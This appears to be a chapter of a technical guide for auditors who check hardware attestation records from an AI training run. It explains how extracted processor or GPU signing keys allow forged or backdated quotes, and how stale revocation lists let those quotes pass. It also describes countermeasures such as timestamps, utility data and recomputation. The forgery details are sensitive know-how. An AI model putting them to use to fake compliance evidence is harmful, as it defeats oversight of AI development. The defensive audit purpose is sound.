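The firmware flaws discussed so far can make a genuine report untrue, but they leave the signing keys inside the hardware. If somebody extracts a key, the auditor can no longer assume that the hardware produced the report. She has to work out which reports the key could have signed, and from what date.

### What the holder of a key can claim

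An Intel device key works for only one machine and one firmware level. A key from server 12 therefore cannot produce a quote from server 13. Intel (2020) describes the key as unique to a processor or platform and to its TCB, which here means the hardware and the Provisioning Certification Enclave. The device certificate lists the version numbers of both, and the key's holder cannot change them.

The TDX module's version is in the body of the quote, not in the certificate, so whoever holds the key can write any version there. Suppose the company left server 60 on module 1.5.16 after recovery 21 and extracted the server's key in 2030. It could then sign quotes for February 2026 that list module 1.5.24, and the server would appear to have been patched on time. It could also forge the measurements and REPORTDATA.

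| Extracted secret | Machines it covers | Firmware the holder can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Intel device key | One server | One platform level, with any TDX module |
| AMD chip key (VCEK) | One chip | One combination of versions |
| AMD provider key (VLEK) | The provider's chips that share it | One combination of versions |
| AMD chip seed | One chip | Every version |
| NVIDIA attestation key | One GPU | One set of firmware |

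A forger would need 128 device keys to fake the quotes for the whole run. Extracting that many would be a lot of work for a thief, but an owner has all the servers in its own building and five years to do it.

An attacker with an extracted processor key cannot sign GPU reports but can forge a processor quote that contains the hash of eight real GPU reports. The auditor relies on the processor's quote to show that the GPUs worked for a protected virtual machine. SC Media reported that extracted processor keys could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing.

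### A new key for each firmware version

Intel and AMD both compute the signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers:

key for version v = F(device secret, v)

F is a one-way function, so nobody can recover the secret from a key. On Intel machines the secret is a root key that differs for each processor, and Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation* explains that Intel keeps a copy. For multiprocessor servers, Intel derives the public half of each device key from the platform's root keys and certifies it. In a dispute between governments, one side could object that Intel, or anyone able to compel Intel, could compute the private half too.

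Suppose a thief has the key for version 5. The vendor releases a fix as version 6, and the updated chip computes a different key. The thief cannot compute that key without the device secret, so a verifier that requires version 6 rejects everything he signs.

This protects somebody checking a server today but not the auditor, because a backdated quote signed with the version 5 key shows the firmware she expects from 2025. An update cannot destroy a stolen copy of the key, and the old certificate may still be valid. On AMD, the thief could also request a new certificate for the old version.

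Some recoveries don't change the key. Recovery 21 concerned only the TDX module, so it should have left the device keys of all 128 servers unchanged. A key extracted in January 2026 could still sign quotes that pass list 21.

### The false quotes of November 2025

On 28 October 2025, four days before the example run starts, Intel announced in *TEE.fail* (2025) that researchers had extended an earlier physical attack from third-generation Xeons to the fourth and fifth generations and Xeon 6. Intel said its position was still that its products are not meant to withstand physical attacks of this type. The same day, AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation, for the same reason.

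The researchers also built a bot that signed false quotes with a genuine SGX attestation key. In response, Intel updated its revocation lists and asked verifiers to make sure their copy dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. With the new list, the bot's quotes should fail. But the sample verification tool that the researchers supplied with the bot used a saved copy of the old list, so it still accepted them.

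The example archive could have the same defect. If the company's cache downloaded Intel's 30-day list on the morning of 9 November, that copy stayed valid until about 9 December, and every check until then could have used that copy, which lacked the new entry. The auditor's historical pass would repeat the mistake because it uses the list from the time of the report.

She should therefore look up each device certificate in every later revocation list in the archive, including the copy from April 2026. A server can have several certificates, one for each firmware level. If Intel has revoked one of them, she should be suspicious of the others too, since whoever obtained that key had access to the machine.

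After a revocation, the company may be unable to replace a lost certificate, because Intel refuses certificate requests for a platform with a revoked processor.

### The seed behind AMD Milan's keys

A leak of the device secret is worse than a leak of one key. On 13 May 2026, Shen and Qin reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) that they had extracted the seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, derive their version-specific keys. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), treat the result as established and say it makes forged reports possible on those processors.

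AMD's own account is less direct. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a bulletin from 11 August 2026, thanks Shen for reporting a problem that could let somebody run code on the chip's security processor. It does not mention the seed, so the link to the paper is an inference from the name and the subject. The two accounts also differ in scope:

| | Shen and Qin | AMD |
|---|---|---|
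| Processors | EPYC Milan | EPYC 7003 (Milan), 8004, 9004 and 9005 |
| Result | Extraction of the seed | Possible code execution on the security processor |
| Access | "Software-only", according to the title | Physical access |

AMD's wider list of processors is not evidence that anyone has extracted a seed from the newer ones. The disagreement about whether extraction requires physical access matters more to an audit, because administrators can run software on a server without touching it. Until that is settled, the auditor should ask who administered a Milan server as well as who had physical access to it.

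AMD released its mitigation for EPYC 9005 on 10 November 2025 and for Milan on 2 December, months before either publication. So AMD and whoever reported the problem already knew of it in the early days of the example run.

Once a thief has the seed, the usual remedy of releasing a fix and raising the version number no longer works, because the thief can compute the new key too. A Milan version has four numbers, and according to AMD, three can range from 0 to 127 and the fourth, for the microcode, from 0 to 255. That allows about 537 million combinations. Someone with one seed can compute the key for each of them, and AMD will certify any combination that does not go beyond its latest firmware.

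The mitigation does not prevent forgery for a chip whose seed has already been extracted. A patched processor sets a bit in its reports, but a forger with the seed can set the same bit. AMD also notes that the Milan update left the boot loader's version number unchanged. If the other three version numbers also stayed the same, a patched chip signs with the same key as before.

AMD could use its revocation list only to revoke all Milan chips at once, including those of honest owners, so an auditor with Milan reports has to set her own rule for accepting them. The sensible rule is to require proof that each report existed before anyone could have extracted that chip's seed.

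### Revocation date and compromise date

A revocation list gives a revocation date for each certificate on it. Under RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates and revocation lists, this is the date the issuer processed the revocation. The standard also has an optional field, the invalidity date, for the date the key was compromised, as far as the issuer knows or suspects. The auditor wants this date, which can be earlier than the revocation date.

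She will probably not find an invalidity date. The list format that Intel (2020) published does not specify a field for that date or for the revocation reason, and neither does AMD's specification. Intel could still include either field in an entry, so she should look. Some issuers do support the invalidity date, such as Entrust, whose *CRL Profile* also includes a field indicating that the list keeps expired certificates. If Intel's lists had that second field, the auditor would know whether server 12's expired certificate should still appear there.

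Issuers of website certificates may follow a different convention. Mozilla, which decides which issuers its browser trusts, says they should change the revocation date itself if they learn that a key leaked earlier. The revocation date can therefore mean different things on different lists, so the auditor should read the issuer's policy before relying on that date.

Even an invalidity date is only as accurate as the issuer's information. Intel could act against the bot because its makers published what they had done. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, they first reported to Intel in April 2025, about seven months before the revocation, so the key may have been outside the hardware for some of that time. If a company extracts its own keys and tells nobody, the extraction won't appear on any revocation list.

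The auditor has to estimate for herself when the signing key was extracted. The earliest plausible date is the first day that somebody with a motive had the necessary access to the machine.

### Three quotes from server 12

Suppose a cloud provider with no stake in the audit ran the 128 servers. It sold server 12 to a dealer on 6 March 2028. False quotes from that server appeared in the spring, and Intel revoked the server's certificate on 10 June. Nobody knows when the buyer extracted the key, so the auditor treats 6 March as the earliest plausible date for the leak.

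| Quote | Earliest proof that it existed | Judged by the revocation date | Judged by the earliest plausible leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2025 | Timestamp from the same day | Passes | Accept |
| 16 November 2025 | Timestamp from 2 May 2028 | Passes | Inconclusive |
| 17 November 2025 | None before the audit | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The quote of 15 November was timestamped before the key leaked, so it is genuine, because nobody outside the hardware could have signed it then. The revocation affects only the current pass, so the auditor then considers firmware flaws as she would for any genuine quote.

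The company found the quote dated 16 November on a backup disk in 2028 and had it timestamped. ETSI's procedure accepts the quote because the timestamp shows that it existed five weeks before the revocation. But by then the buyer had had the server for eight weeks, long enough to extract the signing key and forge the quote. The auditor should run the procedure with 6 March in place of the revocation date, which changes the result to INDETERMINATE.

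Without a timestamp, the signature on the quote of 17 November is convincing only if the key stayed safe until someone outside the company received the quote on 1 March 2031. Server 12's key leaked before then. Even if it hadn't, the auditor would need to know where the server had been for more than five years, including after its retirement. With a timestamp, she would need to account only for the time up to the stamp.

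The chain of entry hashes in REPORTDATA can make the last two quotes usable. If the entry for 18 November has a timestamp from that day, the entries for 16 and 17 November must have existed by then. One timestamp token from 28 February 2026 would also cover the server's entire chain if no entry is missing, but it would prove only that the quotes existed by the end of February. The auditor should therefore try to rebuild the chain before rejecting a quote.

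Without the chain, she can look for a copy of the quote that left the company early. A verifier service may have kept a record of it, or a customer may have received it by email in 2026. If she finds no such copy, she should treat the quote as a statement by the company and give the hardware signature no weight.

### When the company owned the servers

However, if the company owned the machines and could have extracted the keys before 1 November 2025, the earliest plausible leak falls before every timestamp, so no timestamp can separate genuine quotes from forged ones. The auditor cannot dismiss this possibility, because Cybersecurity Help says the flaw was first reported to Intel in April 2025, and Intel lists the example's generation of Xeon among those affected.

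Random requests from an outside party don't solve this either, because a company with the key can answer each one within seconds with whatever measurements it likes. The company cannot revise the quotes afterwards, so they amount to its own dated declarations. They can be compared with other evidence and used to hold the company responsible if a declaration proves false.

The usual trust in the physical host fails here. Asad and colleagues note that in current clouds, the company trusted as the host is usually also the distrusted operator of the hypervisor. Intel advises anyone who relies on a report to consider the physical protection of the machine behind it, and says that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. If a cloud provider confirms that all 128 device certificates belong to its servers and that it had those servers in its custody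 throughout, the auditor can return to the three cases above. She cannot do so if the certificates belong to the company she is auditing.

Owning the processor when the run starts is not enough to make its reports trustworthy, because its key can leak earlier. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a question on Intel's forum, Elod points out that someone could extract the key from a second-hand processor months or years before it is installed and use it later. Elod asked which recovery procedures Intel supports, and whether locking up an inspected machine would be enough. The question had no reply as of November 2025.

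For its next run, the company could try to deal with this in advance:

1. It buys new servers, and an outside inspector records the serial numbers at delivery.
2. The inspector watches a factory reset, which gives a multiprocessor server new platform keys, and the registration that follows.
3. The inspector seals the servers and returns during the run, without notice, to check the seals.

The reset should make any device key taken earlier useless for the new registration. But Intel does not describe it as a remedy for a leak, and it might not help if someone had obtained a deeper secret from the processor. The seals provide most of the protection, but neither they nor the reset can help a run that has already ended.

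### Evidence from outside the hardware

When the reports can't be trusted, the auditor may still be able to establish much of what happened. She should start with the timestamps, because a stolen Intel key doesn't affect a timestamp authority's signature. If the daily trees included the checkpoints' hashes, the company can still prove that the checkpoints existed in 2025, even if someone forged the quotes.

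| Evidence | Who holds it | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | The company | The order of events, the data used and the progress of the run | The company could have written them later, unless it had them stamped |
| Electricity data | The utility or data centre | That a large load ran on particular days | What the machines computed |
| Invoices and bank records | The provider, suppliers and banks | The number of servers, their location and the rental dates | What the machines computed |
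| Partial recomputation | Anyone with the checkpoints and data | That one checkpoint leads to the next with the declared data | When and where the original run took place |

The auditor can check the logs against the saved checkpoints. A training log usually records the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, at regular intervals. She loads a checkpoint, measures its loss on the same data and compares the result with the log. This takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, so she can do it for all 120 days.

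Electricity data is harder to invent because someone outside the company holds it. If each server draws 10 kilowatts, the cluster uses 1.28 megawatts, or about 3.7 million kilowatt-hours over 120 days, before cooling. A three-hour restart should appear as a dip in the hourly readings at the time given in the company's note. The comparison is much weaker if the meter also covers many other machines. Utilities may not keep hourly readings for five years, so the company should request them soon after the run and have them timestamped.

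For a rented cluster, invoices are the easiest check. The provider's records should show 128 servers of the right type from November to March, and a bank can confirm the payments. A company that owns its cluster can instead produce purchase and support contracts, and the auditor can compare the GPU serial numbers in them with the GPU reports.

Recomputation reveals the most about the training itself, and the number of segments matters as much as the total amount of computing. Suppose the company used undeclared data on 12 of the 120 days. If the auditor repeats ten random days, she has about a 67 percent chance of picking at least one of the 12. Repeating 40 random six-hour segments instead raises the chance to about 99 percent and takes the same 245,760 GPU-hours. The second test requires checkpoints every six hours, and the company has to decide during the run to keep them.

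The segments should include the start of the run. Otherwise the company could have started with a model it had already trained in secret, and every later segment would still pass the audit. The auditor generates the starting weights for the first segment herself from the declared random settings.

Without timestamps, a company could have produced the whole set of checkpoints in 2030, and recomputation would not expose it. But the example company released its model on 1 June 2026, so a customer who installed a copy that summer may still have the weights. If the hash of those weights matches the final checkpoint, the model existed by then. If customers only had access over the internet, the auditor can run the final checkpoint on questions that customers saved in 2026 and compare the answers, although small differences in software can change the wording. A match dates the final model but does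 not show which firmware the 128 servers ran, and no other record outside the hardware is likely to show that either.
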